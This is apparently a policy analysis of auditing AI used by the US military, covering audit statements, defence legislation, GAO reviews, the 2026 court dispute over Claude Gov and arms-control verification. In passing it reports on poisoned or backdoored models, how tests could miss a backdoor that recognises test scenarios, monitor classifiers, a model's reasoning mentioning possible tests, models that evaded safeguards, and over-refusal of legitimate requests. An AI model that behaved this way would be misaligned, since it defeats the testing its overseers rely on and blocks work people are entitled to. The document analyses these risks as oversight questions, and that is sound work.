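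But the reply doesn't justify lowering the threshold or having no threshold at all. An agency can state what a model will be used for and how often it is allowed to fail without understanding the model's weights. If the agency can't specify the use, it has a reason to approve a narrower one. It can also put a gate around the model, and engineers can specify that gate in full and hold it to a safety integrity level (SIL).

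The criticism about who sets the threshold is also valid. Khlaaf and Myers West draw on Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who pioneered risk analysis and held that in a democracy technologists should only measure the risk, while the public decides how much to accept. The assurance levels don't determine how much risk is acceptable. An auditor can report with great confidence that an assistant fails once in 1,000 answers, but someone accountable to the public has to decide whether to accept that rate.

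### What an audit statement must contain

An empty statement, invented here as an example, might read: "An independent review, using rigorous testing, found with high confidence that the assistant is safe and reliable, and raised no significant concerns." All of this could be true, but a reader couldn't check any of it. The table compares it with a credible statement of the imagined audit, which includes the contents that Brundage and colleagues recommend and several that earlier sections showed to be necessary.

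| What the statement must give | Empty version | Credible version |
|---|---|---|
| The claim | "Safe and reliable" | When asked in English about a unit missing from its files, the assistant invents one in fewer than one in 1,000 answers |
| The system | "The assistant" | Build 12, with hashes of its weights, standing instructions and tools |
| The auditor | "An independent review" | The firm's name, the lead auditor's signature, who paid, and any ties to the vendor or the agency |
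| Access, and what was refused | Nothing | Queries, internals, samples of training records and 20 interviews; the agency refused access to live logs and servers |
| Tests and results | "Rigorous testing" | 3,000 unrelated questions, no failures, upper bound of one in 1,000 at 95 percent confidence; the model's reasoning mentioned a possible test in 600 of them, and the other 2,400 support a bound of one in 800 |
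| What the auditor took on trust | Nothing | That the live system matches the tested one, and that the file index is correct |
| Assurance level | "High confidence" | AAL-1, for lack of evidence from the live network |
| Redactions | Nothing | Two passages, neither of which affects the conclusion; hash of the full report attached |
| Expiry | Nothing | When any listed part changes, or after six months |
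| Recommendations and disputes | "No significant concerns" | Daily attestation from every live server; the agency's written objection attached |

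## What governments require and what official reviews have found

A credible audit statement depends on someone keeping records and agreeing to give auditors access. Congress and the White House have begun to require some record-keeping and access for military AI. Most of the new requirements protect models from theft and tampering, and few would show how the Department uses a model after acquiring it.

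### Section 1513 and its deadlines

Congress uses the annual National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) to give the Department instructions. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (U.S. Congress, 2025), enacted on December 18, 2025, requires the secretary of defense to write a security framework for the AI that the Department acquires. The framework must cover insider threats, poisoned data, tampering, theft, continuous monitoring and incident reporting. The secretary must then change the procurement rules, or take similar action, so that companies that develop, host or store these systems follow the framework.

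Once that happens, an auditor could compare a vendor's monitoring records and incident reports with a written standard. This would help with limits on who can reach or alter a model. It would do little for limits on how the model is used, because the procurement duties fall on contractors, and an analyst who misuses a secure model does not breach them.

The section's only fixed deadline required the secretary to update the congressional defence committees on progress by June 16, 2026. The section does not require anyone to publish that update, so the lack of a public one is not evidence that the Department missed the deadline. The framework has no deadline, and although it must contain timelines and milestones, the Department sets them.

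The section also requires the Department to build on its existing security programmes where it can, including the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification. In July 2026 the Department halted the phase of that programme that would have required outside certifiers, but kept contractors' self-assessments (Wakeman, 2026, *Pentagon halts Phase 2 of cybersecurity certification program, launches 60-day ‘reform’ review*). On September 9 officials were still reading contractors' comments on the reform (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*). An AI framework built on the programme as it stood then would rely on contractors' self-assessments instead of independent audits.

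The U.S. Congress's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* comes closer to auditing the models by creating a team to develop a standard way of assessing them. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, note that the team has until June 2027 to finish the method and that the Department has until January 2028 to assess its major systems. By then the Department will probably have replaced most of the models it uses today. Congress set no performance thresholds, and it defined a major system as one with at least 500 users a year. That definition covers GenAI.mil but excludes a model that helps forty officers plan missile defence, even though that model's failures could be far worse.

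Other deadlines are just as hard for outsiders to follow. The Department had until April 1, 2026, to set up a steering committee on advanced AI. At the end of June, Basumallik and colleagues found no public material showing whether it had done so, but the law doesn't require the Department to announce the committee's creation.

### Voluntary access before release

An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which AI companies give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. Thirty days is enough time for extensive automated testing, but the results wouldn't apply to a fine-tuned version on a classified network.

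The order disclaims any licensing requirement. But on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until July 1. An October analysis in Lawfare, a national-security law publication, called the overall arrangement a licensing system in practice. The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. The public can therefore read the order but has no official account of what the government tests for or what a company must do if its model fails.

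### Two Senate bills on reporting

Senator Kirsten Gillibrand has backed two proposals on reporting by AI contractors. She introduced S. 4656, the U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), on June 2. She proposed the second, reported on October 8, with Senator Jim Banks. Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, calls it the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act. Both would require AI contractors to report incidents such as stolen weights within 72 hours, and dangerous vulnerabilities or worrying model behaviour within seven days. Only S. 4656 would also limit what the Department itself may do.

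S. 4656 would create a category of high-consequence uses. It would cover target recommendation for lethal operations, including the target lists that OpenAI's clause on autonomous weapons does not cover. Before the Department deployed such a system, a senior official would have to confirm in writing that the Department had tested it realistically, documented its known limitations, and set up logging and continuous monitoring. The Department would normally have to notify the armed services committees 15 days before the first deployment and name the people accountable. An auditor with the committees' access would at least know that the system existed and which records to ask for.

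The bill would also forbid the Department from using AI to assign a risk score to a US person inside the country or to keep a watchlist on one, among other things. Auditors can look for scores and watchlists in files, so this ban is easier to check than a promise not to conduct "deliberate tracking". The drafting still needs work, because it is unclear whether an exception for activities that federal law expressly authorizes, on documented grounds, applies to all six banned purposes or only to the last, where it appears. The bill also calls for logs "sufficient to support oversight", which leaves the Department to decide what is sufficient.

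The October bill would apply to companies with AI deals worth $100 million or more. They would have to tell the Department who can access their models' weights, describe their security measures, and disclose past cases in which a model evaded safeguards or acted without being asked. Every 90 days they would have to certify that this information was still accurate and complete. Vincent quotes Banks as wanting to give the Pentagon "the visibility it needs to stop insider threats". The bill would not give vendors any more information about the Department.

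Both bills set reporting deadlines that run from when a company discovers a problem, so neither deadline helps with an incident that nobody has looked for. Anthropic's July review, for example, missed a January 2026 intrusion by one of its models. A reporting rule would work better if companies also had to search old records at set intervals.

Neither bill had become law by early December. The reporting rules may have a better chance as part of the next defence authorization act, and Banks has described them as part of that act in Fox's *Sen. Jim Banks warns of Chinese insider threats in US AI labs*. A weaker version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, was already circulating in June and would have the secretary issue voluntary guidance on insider threats.

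| Measure | What it would let an auditor see | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Section 1513 | Vendors' security practices, monitoring and incident reports, measured against a written standard | Law; progress update due June 16, 2026; no deadline for the framework |
| Section 1533 | Assessments of AI systems with at least 500 users a year | Law; method due June 2027, assessments due January 2028 |
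| Section 1061 of the same act | An unclassified notice to Congress, within 30 days, whenever the Department waives its directive on autonomous weapons | Law |
| June 2026 executive order | The model itself, before release, if the auditor works for the government | In force; voluntary; details withheld |
| S. 4656 | Test summaries, logs, named decision-makers, contractors' incident reports | Not enacted; sent to the Senate Armed Services Committee on introduction |
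| Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act | Who can access the weights; security practices; incidents and worrying model behaviour | Not enacted |

Section 1061 is modest, but its wording makes compliance easy to check. It specifies what event requires a notice, when the notice is due and what it must contain, and a waiver with no matching notice would be a clear breach. Basumallik and colleagues propose requiring a second notice whenever a waiver lasts longer than expected.

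### GAO's survey of ten systems

The Department's own rules for "Responsible AI" predate all these measures. It adopted ethical principles in 2020, added six tenets in 2021 covering matters such as governance and the workforce, and divided the work into 64 tasks in 2022. GAO published a review of this work on October 14, 2026. The central office of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO) writes the guidance, and the services and agencies, which the Department calls components, are supposed to carry it out.

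GAO surveyed ten components, including the Army, the Defense Intelligence Agency and Cyber Command, and asked each about one AI system or planned use. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) gives the main results:

| Subject | Answers from the ten components |
|---|---|
| Requirements matching the Responsible AI tenets | Four had none for the chosen case |
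| Continuous monitoring of outputs after deployment | Seven expected it; three did not know |
| Operational risks | Six had identified them; four had not |
| Oversight bodies | Nine had set them up in guidance or begun to |
| Oversight activities | Seven had taken steps to set them up in guidance |

The components did better at creating committees than at specifying what the committees should check. The four cases without matching requirements may well have had others, such as accuracy or speed, but an auditor would have had no requirement against which to test whether those systems followed the Department's own tenets. The three uncertain answers about monitoring are nearly as bad. If the office responsible for a system doesn't know whether anyone will monitor its outputs, an auditor can't count on finding records of them later.

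In their written responses, the Marine Corps said that Responsible AI tools were not available on classified systems, and the Air Force said that vendors' proprietary models revealed too little about their data, algorithms or characteristics, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026). An outside auditor would also face these obstacles.

Ten cases cannot show how common these gaps are. The Department had reported 378 AI uses by February 2026, and CDAO officials thought the real number was probably higher. GAO did not choose its ten cases at random, and it cautioned against generalizing from them. Even in a random sample, four out of ten would be consistent with a true share of about 12 to 74 percent, at 95 percent confidence. The survey also relied on components' own accounts, and it closed in August 2025, five months before the new AI strategy. Still, four cases are enough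 to refute any claim that the tenets shaped the requirements for every system.

The evidence about the central office doesn't depend on the sample. By February 2026 its Responsible AI Division had filled three of ten authorized posts, and CDAO officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the rest during a restructuring. The office's records listed 29 of the 64 tasks as unfinished in April 2026, nearly four years after the Department set them. The council responsible for coordinating the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, partly because its staff were busy with a toolkit for generative AI. Officials from four components said that during this gap they had run into problems that collaboration would have helped with.

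GAO recommended a charter for the council and action on the division's staffing. The Department agreed to both by email, but both remained open in late October, with no completion date. Its record on earlier advice gives some reason to doubt that it will follow through. When GAO recommended a timeline for defining the AI workforce, the Department partially agreed. In August 2024 it sent a plan to label the relevant jobs by September 2026, but it had provided nothing further by September 2025. GAO now suggests that Congress consider ordering the Department to carry out such recommendations.

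The meaning of "Responsible AI" has also changed since the survey. GAO notes that the term now includes the January 2026 requirement to use models without vendors' limits on lawful military uses. A component could therefore meet this part of the definition by removing a vendor's limits, even if it had set none of its own.

### Test and data terms in AI purchases

An auditor's access often depends on a contract signed years earlier. A testing clause can let the buyer try a new version before it goes live, and a data-rights clause can specify whether the buyer may keep and share the logs. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (April 2026) examined 13 AI purchases at four agencies, including four purchases at the Department, and reviewed 44 contracts and agreements.

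GAO found that none of the four agencies systematically collected lessons from these purchases, because agency policy didn't require it. As a result, the agencies were missing chances to reuse good contract terms on data rights and testing. The White House budget office had told agencies to share such knowledge through a common online repository, but officials at all four said they were not prepared to. All four agreed to change their policies. GAO again used a small sample that it did not choose at random, and the latest agreement it covered dates from February 2025, before the Department's big contracts for chatbots and agents.

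Some of the buying methods GAO described make auditing harder. In some cases a company offered a capability before the agency had any specific requirements for AI, so an auditor has no standard set in advance to check it against. Some agencies also bought AI as a continuing service. Unless the contract requires the company to report changes to the model, the agency may not know that its old test results no longer apply.

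### Cuts to the operational test office

The Department already had an internal body for this kind of independent testing, the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation. Congress created it in 1983 so that people outside the weapons programmes would judge whether weapons work in realistic conditions and report to Congress. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered the office cut from 94 people to 46 (30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior executive) and ended its contractor support.

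Hegseth's memo said that an internal review had found redundant and non-essential work, beyond what the law requires, that was slowing the delivery of systems to the forces. The Department expected to save more than $300 million a year. Some of the work may well have been redundant, since the services have their own test agencies, but those agencies are not a full substitute because they belong to the services that want the weapons. The office kept its legal duties but lost half its staff just as the Department was starting to buy AI models that change every few months.

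### Britain's JSP 936

The UK Ministry of Defence set out its AI rules in one directive, JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, published in November 2024. It applies across the ministry and covers a system's life from planning to use. Each major part of the ministry must have a senior officer responsible for AI, and teams must assess ethical risks and refer serious ones upwards. An auditor in Britain would therefore know whom to ask and which assessments should exist. Both are harder to establish under the American mix of tenets, tasks and guidance written by each component.

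The British directive has the same main weakness as the American tenets. The ministry applies its own rules to its own systems, and outsiders can't tell from the directive whether a given unit followed it.

### Does assurance slow adoption?

Hegseth's January 2026 strategy argues bluntly for speed, saying that "speed wins" and that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". If an adversary fields a useful system a year earlier, American forces could lose lives and battles that they would not have lost with better tools. Reviews also tend to accumulate, because officials aren't blamed for the delay when they add one but may be blamed for the next accident if they remove one. Congress accepts part of the argument for speed. Section 1513 requires the secretary to weigh the drawbacks of slowing AI development against the benefit of reducing security risks.

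The Department argues the opposite in its 2022 plan. According to GAO's summary, the Department expects Responsible AI to speed adoption by overcoming uncertainty and hesitancy. An officer who has no evidence about a targeting assistant will either ignore it or check everything by hand, and neither saves much time. Poor coordination also wastes effort. During the months when the council did not meet, Air Force officials had trouble learning about other components' practices while building their own oversight structure.

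Adoption figures don't support the second argument very well. GenAI.mil reached almost 1.7 million users while the Responsible AI Division had only a few staff, so limited assurance didn't stop people from using AI for office work. Hesitancy is more plausible where a mistake could kill someone, but the number of users doesn't measure whether officers in those jobs trust the model's output.

The argument for speed is strongest against long reviews that must finish before anyone can use a system. Writing 39,000 realistic target files, the number calculated earlier for the Iran campaign, would take a long time. The argument is much weaker against logging, permission lists and daily hashes, which engineers can set up during installation and then leave running during ordinary use. Cutting these would save very little time, and nobody can recreate the missing records after something goes wrong.

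## The dispute over Claude on US military networks, claim by claim

In 2026 Anthropic and the Department argued in two federal courts over what an AI vendor can do to a model that the military is using. The lawsuits made public an unusual amount of detail about how Claude ran on military networks, though nearly all of it came from the two sides' own statements.

### How the dispute began

According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), US intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Department used Claude Gov, a set of models for national-security customers, through other companies' platforms. The usage policy allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but it always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. That autumn,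 while discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, the Department told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of the restrictions but kept those two bans.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave partly technical reasons in emails to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer. Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, he wrote, and using it for surveillance might collect more about Americans than the user intended. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the Department's terms and said the Department's other vendors would never hold "veto power" over it. Anthropic refused. On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, and Hegseth ordered the Department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. The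 Department formally did so on March 3 under two statutes. Anthropic challenged the designation under one statute before Judge Rita Lin in California, and the designation under the other in the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit.

An Anthropic executive had also alarmed the Department earlier by asking a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation abroad. News reports in the court record identify the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president on January 3, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026). Michael wrote that the episode raised "material doubts" about whether Anthropic would make its software stop working. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Department before the designation that the company did not object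 to that use of Claude.

### The claims and the evidence for them

| Claim | Who made it | Who could check it | Evidence offered | What stayed unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has no remote shut-off | Anthropic | The Department and the cloud providers | Sworn statement | Whether anyone inspected the servers and their connections |
| Anthropic cannot see prompts | Anthropic | The Department, cloud providers and contractors | Sworn statement | What users pass on when they report a problem |
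| Anthropic cannot alter a deployed model | Anthropic | The Department, by comparing hashes | Sworn statement | Whether anyone compares them |
| The two use limits exist only in the contract | Anthropic | The Department, from logs; Anthropic, from training records | Usage policy; sworn statement | Whether users kept to the limits; whether training makes Claude Gov resist the banned uses |
| Claude Gov records risk scores that Anthropic cannot read | Anthropic | Whoever holds the scores | Sworn statement | Who reads them and how accurate they are |
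| The Department tests each new model before use | Anthropic; the Department later relied on this too | The Department, cloud providers and official auditors | General description of the tests | Number of tests, pass marks and results |
| Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation | The Department | The Department | Four-page memo; Michael's declaration | How Anthropic could do it |
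| Anthropic could poison a future version | The Department | The Department and Anthropic together, in part | The opacity of AI models; Anthropic's conduct in the dispute | Whether tests would catch it; whether Anthropic would ever do it |
| Anthropic wanted an approval role in operations | The Department | Both, from notes of a meeting on December 4, 2025 | Michael's memo and declaration | What exactly Anthropic proposed |
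| OpenAI can verify that the Department respects its limits | OpenAI | OpenAI and the Department | Public announcement | What its staff can read and how many breaches they would catch |

The main evidence for Anthropic's technical claims is a sworn statement by Thiyagu Ramasamy, its head of public sector. Lin treated these claims as undisputed because the Department offered no evidence against them, and a court can do this without anyone inspecting a server.

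The Department's silence is still some evidence against a back door, because the Department controlled the systems and had every reason to tell the court if it found one. It also said that it was auditing its existing Anthropic technology for malicious or unintended intrusions, and it never claimed to have found any. But the public doesn't know what that audit examined. Even the lowest assurance level described earlier requires an auditor to query the model, and neither court did.

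### What Anthropic could see and do

The Department could have checked the first three claims with simple tests. Engineers could have looked for a remote shut-off by running a copy of the system with all outside connections blocked and seeing whether it kept working. They could also have set its clock forward a year to check for an expiring licence. Daily hashes of the weights would have shown whether anyone had altered them. The Department has since moved most of its classified work to other models, so anyone checking the original deployment now would need saved copies of the servers, network settings and logs.

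"Cannot see prompts" probably means that Anthropic has no independent access to them. The company responds to the Department's feedback, and someone reporting a bad answer may well include the prompt that produced it. An auditor could check whether this happens by reading the support messages.

Lin found that the two limits on military use were purely contractual and that Anthropic could not enforce them technologically. Commercial versions of Claude have safeguards that detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has only a monitor that gives each prompt a risk score and cannot change what the model does. If an analyst had used Claude Gov to surveil thousands of Americans, Anthropic would have had no way to stop it and might never have found out.

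Even if the limit on Claude Gov was purely contractual, the model's training might still have led it to refuse some of what the contract banned. Anthropic trains its models to follow human values and intentions, and in 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with the agency and its partners to fix the problem. Testers could check whether Claude Gov refuses by giving it realistic surveillance and targeting tasks, but neither side produced results from such tests in court.

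The risk scores could be very useful to an auditor. Nobody has published the real rates, so the ones in this example are invented. Suppose users send a million prompts a month, 1,000 of them break a limit, and the monitor flags 80 percent of those breaches and 1 percent of everything else. It would flag 800 breaches and 9,990 other prompts, so about 7 percent of flagged prompts would be breaches, compared with 0.1 percent of all prompts. A random sample of 300 flagged prompts would contain about 22 breaches, while a sample of the same size from the whole log would probably contain none. The auditor would also have to sample unflagged prompts to estimate how many breaches the monitor missed.

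### From a shut-off to a poisoned update

Michael's memo of March 2 was the Department's whole risk analysis. In it, he warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations", and raised the possibility of hidden biases and backdoors. In a declaration to the court on March 17, he called it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation.

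A week later he filed another declaration that dropped this claim and discussed only the risk from updates. By the summer, government lawyers wrote that real-time access "is not DoW's true concern" and that the threat was "model poisoning". They argued that Anthropic could secretly change a model's behaviour before delivering it, whatever the contract said.

Lin took the change as one sign that the stated reasons were a pretext. A kinder reading is that the Department had misunderstood the technology and dropped only the part that was wrong. The memo had mentioned backdoors from the start, although the shut-off was its main concern, and a vendor can tamper with a model during training without any connection to a military network.

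The risk of a poisoned update applies to every vendor, and the Department conceded in court that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Replacing Claude with ChatGPT or Grok does not remove that risk, so the case for excluding Anthropic in particular depended on whether the company could be trusted. As grounds for distrust, the Department cited Anthropic's refusal of the Department's terms, its public criticism and the executive's question about the January operation.

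Lin found no articulable basis for expecting sabotage, partly because Michael emailed Amodei on March 4, the day after the formal designation, that the Department and Anthropic were "very close" to a contract. The email is good evidence that Michael did not expect sabotage, but it has no bearing on what Anthropic could do.

### What testing a new version could show

To update Claude, Anthropic has to train a replacement model, because it can't patch Claude like ordinary software. Before each replacement goes into use, the Department and the cloud providers test it with prompts that resemble real work, then compare its answers with baselines and with people's answers. Anthropic doesn't run or supervise these tests. Lin noted that the Department had offered no evidence that the tests would miss a planted fault. That lack of evidence helped decide the legal question, but it doesn't show that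 the tests would find such a fault.

Such tests are good at finding broad changes. Suppose the old version refuses 20 of 1,000 realistic requests and the new one refuses 40 of another 1,000. If the two versions had the same true refusal rate, a gap that large would occur only about one time in 100. The Department would have good reason to hold back the update, even without knowing whether the change was deliberate.

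The tests would be nearly useless against a backdoor with a long random trigger, for the reasons given earlier. But the Department mainly feared that Anthropic would act if it thought its two limits were being broken. A model poisoned for that purpose would have to recognise autonomous warfare or mass surveillance. Testers know both triggers in advance, so they can write thousands of realistic scenarios that include them. The tests could still miss the backdoor if the model recognised the scenarios as tests, or if it needed a further secret signal before misbehaving.

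Anthropic's commercial models show that a vendor can build in limits that some customers don't want. The hidden changes to Fable described earlier worked through the surrounding system. But *Claude现在是赛博田柯宇* (2026), a very critical commentary from Huxiu, reports that Anthropic staff later acknowledged using training to restrict Fable 5.2's abilities in some kinds of AI research. This did not involve Claude Gov or sabotage, but a restriction learned in training can take effect without a remote connection.

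The Department could also demand training records and saved versions of the model before accepting an update. Meanwhile, it could keep using the old version, since a deployed model does not change by itself. The Department decides when a new model goes into use, and Lin relied on this when she rejected the claim of urgency.

### Two rulings under two laws

Lin ruled for Anthropic on August 27. On September 25, the D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 against the company in an opinion by Judge Gregory Katsas.

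| | Lin's ruling in California | D.C. Circuit majority |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, maliciously add functions or otherwise "subvert" a system | Sabotage, maliciously add functions, extract data or otherwise "manipulate" a product |
| Is a bad motive necessary? | Yes; the statute targets covert, hostile acts | No |
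| Anthropic's public criticism | The government unlawfully retaliated for it | It did not cause the exclusion |
| Lack of advance notice | Violated due process | Lawful, because the Department had to act quickly and heard Anthropic afterwards |
| Less drastic measures | No sign that the Department considered any | Hegseth could choose a "clean break" |
| Result | Designation set aside | Designation upheld |

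CCIA, a technology trade association, supported Anthropic in the case. Its *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) says the majority read "manipulate" as skilfully arranging or controlling something, and "deny" as declining to grant it. On these definitions, the court could assume that Anthropic had "noble intentions" and still find a supply chain risk, because the finding depended on what the company did to Claude, not on its motives.

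Anthropic told the court that it had no back door or remote "kill switch". The majority replied that the company shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and that the Department cannot use AI systems "trapped in amber". This is a strong technical point, because although an old model doesn't get worse, better ones appear every few months, and an army that refused every update would soon fall behind. The reply does not contradict Lin's finding that Anthropic could not reach a model already in use, because the majority was discussing the training of new versions.

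Reuters' *Appeals court declines to block Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Katsas also wrote of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail. A model trained to refuse certain requests could do this without a remote switch. The Department's tests could estimate how often it happens.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that words such as "sabotage" in the 2018 law narrow the meaning of "manipulate" to subversive acts carried out by deception. She wrote that the law was not meant to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of its restrictions. She also warned that under the majority's reading, any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

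The difference between the statutes explains much of the disagreement. The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition. But that difference doesn't explain why the courts disagreed about retaliation. The majority held that the Department excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term. Lin pointed to the government's own argument that Anthropic could poison a model whatever the contract said, and concluded that accepting the term would not have avoided the designation. She was also reviewing the orders that Trump and Hegseth had announced on social media, in posts that attacked the company's politics.

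For both rulings, the judges relied on emails, memos and sworn statements, and nobody tested Claude Gov or examined its servers for the courts. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the oral argument in May, Katsas worried that the model was "still unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box". Both remarks would apply equally to the models replacing Claude. The D.C. Circuit decided that Hegseth could lawfully treat Claude as a risk, but neither its ruling nor Lin's established whether Claude had faults.

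In April the government appealed Lin's earlier, temporary order against the designation, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case. Anthropic argues in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Asks Full D.C. Circuit to Rehear Challenge* (2026). The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably grant a rehearing.

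### OpenAI's claim that it can verify its limits

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Department just as Anthropic's relationship with the Department collapsed. OpenAI claims that its cloud-based safety software and cleared staff let it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines. The software includes classifiers, which sort prompts or answers into acceptable and suspect.

If OpenAI's staff can read the prompts, they could catch breaches that Anthropic would never have seen. A request to track a named American, for example, would be fairly easy to recognise. But once an answer leaves OpenAI's systems, they may not know what happens to it. If a model supplies coordinates and an officer copies them into another program, a classifier in OpenAI's cloud will not show whether a person or a machine made the final decision to strike.

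Amodei called the arrangement "safety theater" in an internal memo that leaked to the press. He wrote the memo within hours of losing the Pentagon's business to a direct competitor, so he was not a neutral judge. His objection would be stronger with evidence that the classifiers miss breaches or that the staff cannot see enough to find them. OpenAI has not published evidence that would rebut it either.

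Another objection concerns what OpenAI would do about a breach. Techdirt's *Anthropic stories* quotes a partial transcript in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that they might approve of one military operation and disapprove of another, but "You don't get to weigh in on that." Techdirt objects that this leaves decisions about how the military uses OpenAI's technology entirely to Hegseth. Altman was talking about employees' opinions of military operations, and a company can stay out of those decisions while still acting on breaches of its contract. But OpenAI's claim to verify its limits is worth much less if nothing happens when it finds a breach.

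OpenAI and the Department could measure how well the checking works. Each month, officers could hide 100 prompts that break the limits among real requests and count how many OpenAI's staff report. If the staff reported 90, the detection rate for similar breaches would be between about 82 and 95 percent, at 95 percent confidence. OpenAI could publish that estimate without revealing any of the prompts.

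### Visibility and influence

A vendor needs to see how the military uses its model to enforce a limit on use, but what it sees can also give it influence over operations. Even a question from the vendor can raise concern about that influence. According to the evidence in court, an Anthropic executive only asked a contractor about Claude's role in the January operation, yet Michael treated the question as a reason to doubt that the software would keep working.

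The vendor has the most influence when its software can block requests as they arrive. Such a filter could stop a forbidden search within a second, but it would also block some lawful requests by mistake. That might be a nuisance for an analyst writing a report, but it could be fatal for a ship's crew facing an incoming missile.

If OpenAI's classifiers can block requests, its arrangement could give it more control than Anthropic had, because it could interrupt an operation in a way that Anthropic says it could not. The D.C. Circuit's broad definition of manipulation would seem to cover that too. The Department could reply that OpenAI accepted "all lawful purposes" and so has no reason to block a lawful request. That distinction is reasonable, but it rests on the Department's trust in OpenAI, not on a technical difference that makes OpenAI's model safer.

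Letting cleared vendor staff read a sample of the logs a month later would reduce the vendor's influence. The vendor could not interrupt an operation that had already ended, but it could still complain, go to court or decline to supply the next version. Giving the logs to an independent government auditor would reduce that influence further, and the vendor would have to trust the auditor's finding on whether users had kept to the limits.

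AFPI, a think tank that filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit, argues that a company cannot become embedded in military systems and keep "a private veto over lawful operations". This is a strong argument against letting a vendor block operations during combat, but a much weaker one against letting anyone outside the chain of command read the logs afterwards, since reading a log doesn't stop an operation.

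The dispute over an "approval role" was also partly about timing. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the Department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any say in operations beyond its usage policy. Even if Lin is right, officers under attack could not be expected to wait for a vendor to respond. The two sides could have avoided the problem by agreeing on exceptions in advance, such as a list of missile-defence systems exempt from the limit on autonomous weapons.

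## Verifying limits between rival states

Anthropic and the Department distrusted each other, but they could take their dispute to court, and the Department could test Claude on machines it controlled. Rival states have no such court, and neither side will hand over its weapons for testing. Each also has reason to suspect hardware the other supplies, including the chips that sign attestations.

Inspection is also more dangerous for the state that allows it. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a survey led from Oxford, describes a tradeoff between transparency and security. Nearly any detail of a weapon's design could help an enemy devise countermeasures, and a list of where an army keeps its AI chips could help an enemy target them. Saddam Hussein kept obstructing United Nations inspectors partly because he feared they would expose how his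 security services worked. Refusing to admit inspectors is therefore only weak evidence of cheating.

### What the INF Treaty could measure

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned a class of American and Soviet missiles. The ban covered the Soviet SS-20, which carried three warheads, but not the SS-25, which carried one and looked the same from outside. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) explain in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that inspectors told the two apart by measuring the neutrons coming from each missile's nuclear warheads. Three warheads produce a different neutron pattern from one.

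The measurement worked because the host could not easily change the reading without changing the warheads. It also let inspectors check compliance with the treaty without opening the missile or seeing how the warheads worked.

Weights and code give off no physical signal that inspectors could detect. Suppose a treaty allowed drones that wait for a human order to fire and banned drones that fire on their own. A technician could turn a legal drone into an illegal one by loading a different file. Reading the weights would not settle whether a drone complied. Fujimoto and Benz note that research into models' internals has not yet produced evidence that experts everywhere would accept as conclusive.

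### Counting compute

Inspectors can count chips, though, and training a large model takes a great many of them. Take a training run of 10²⁶ operations on chips that each do 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second:

10²⁶ / (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds

The run would take about 2.9 million chip-days, or 30,000 chips running for 96 days. If each chip and its cooling draw roughly 1.4 kilowatts, the site needs about 42 megawatts, as much as some 35,000 American homes. A rival's satellites and spies would have a fair chance of noticing it. A state that hid only 1,000 chips would need almost eight years for the same run.

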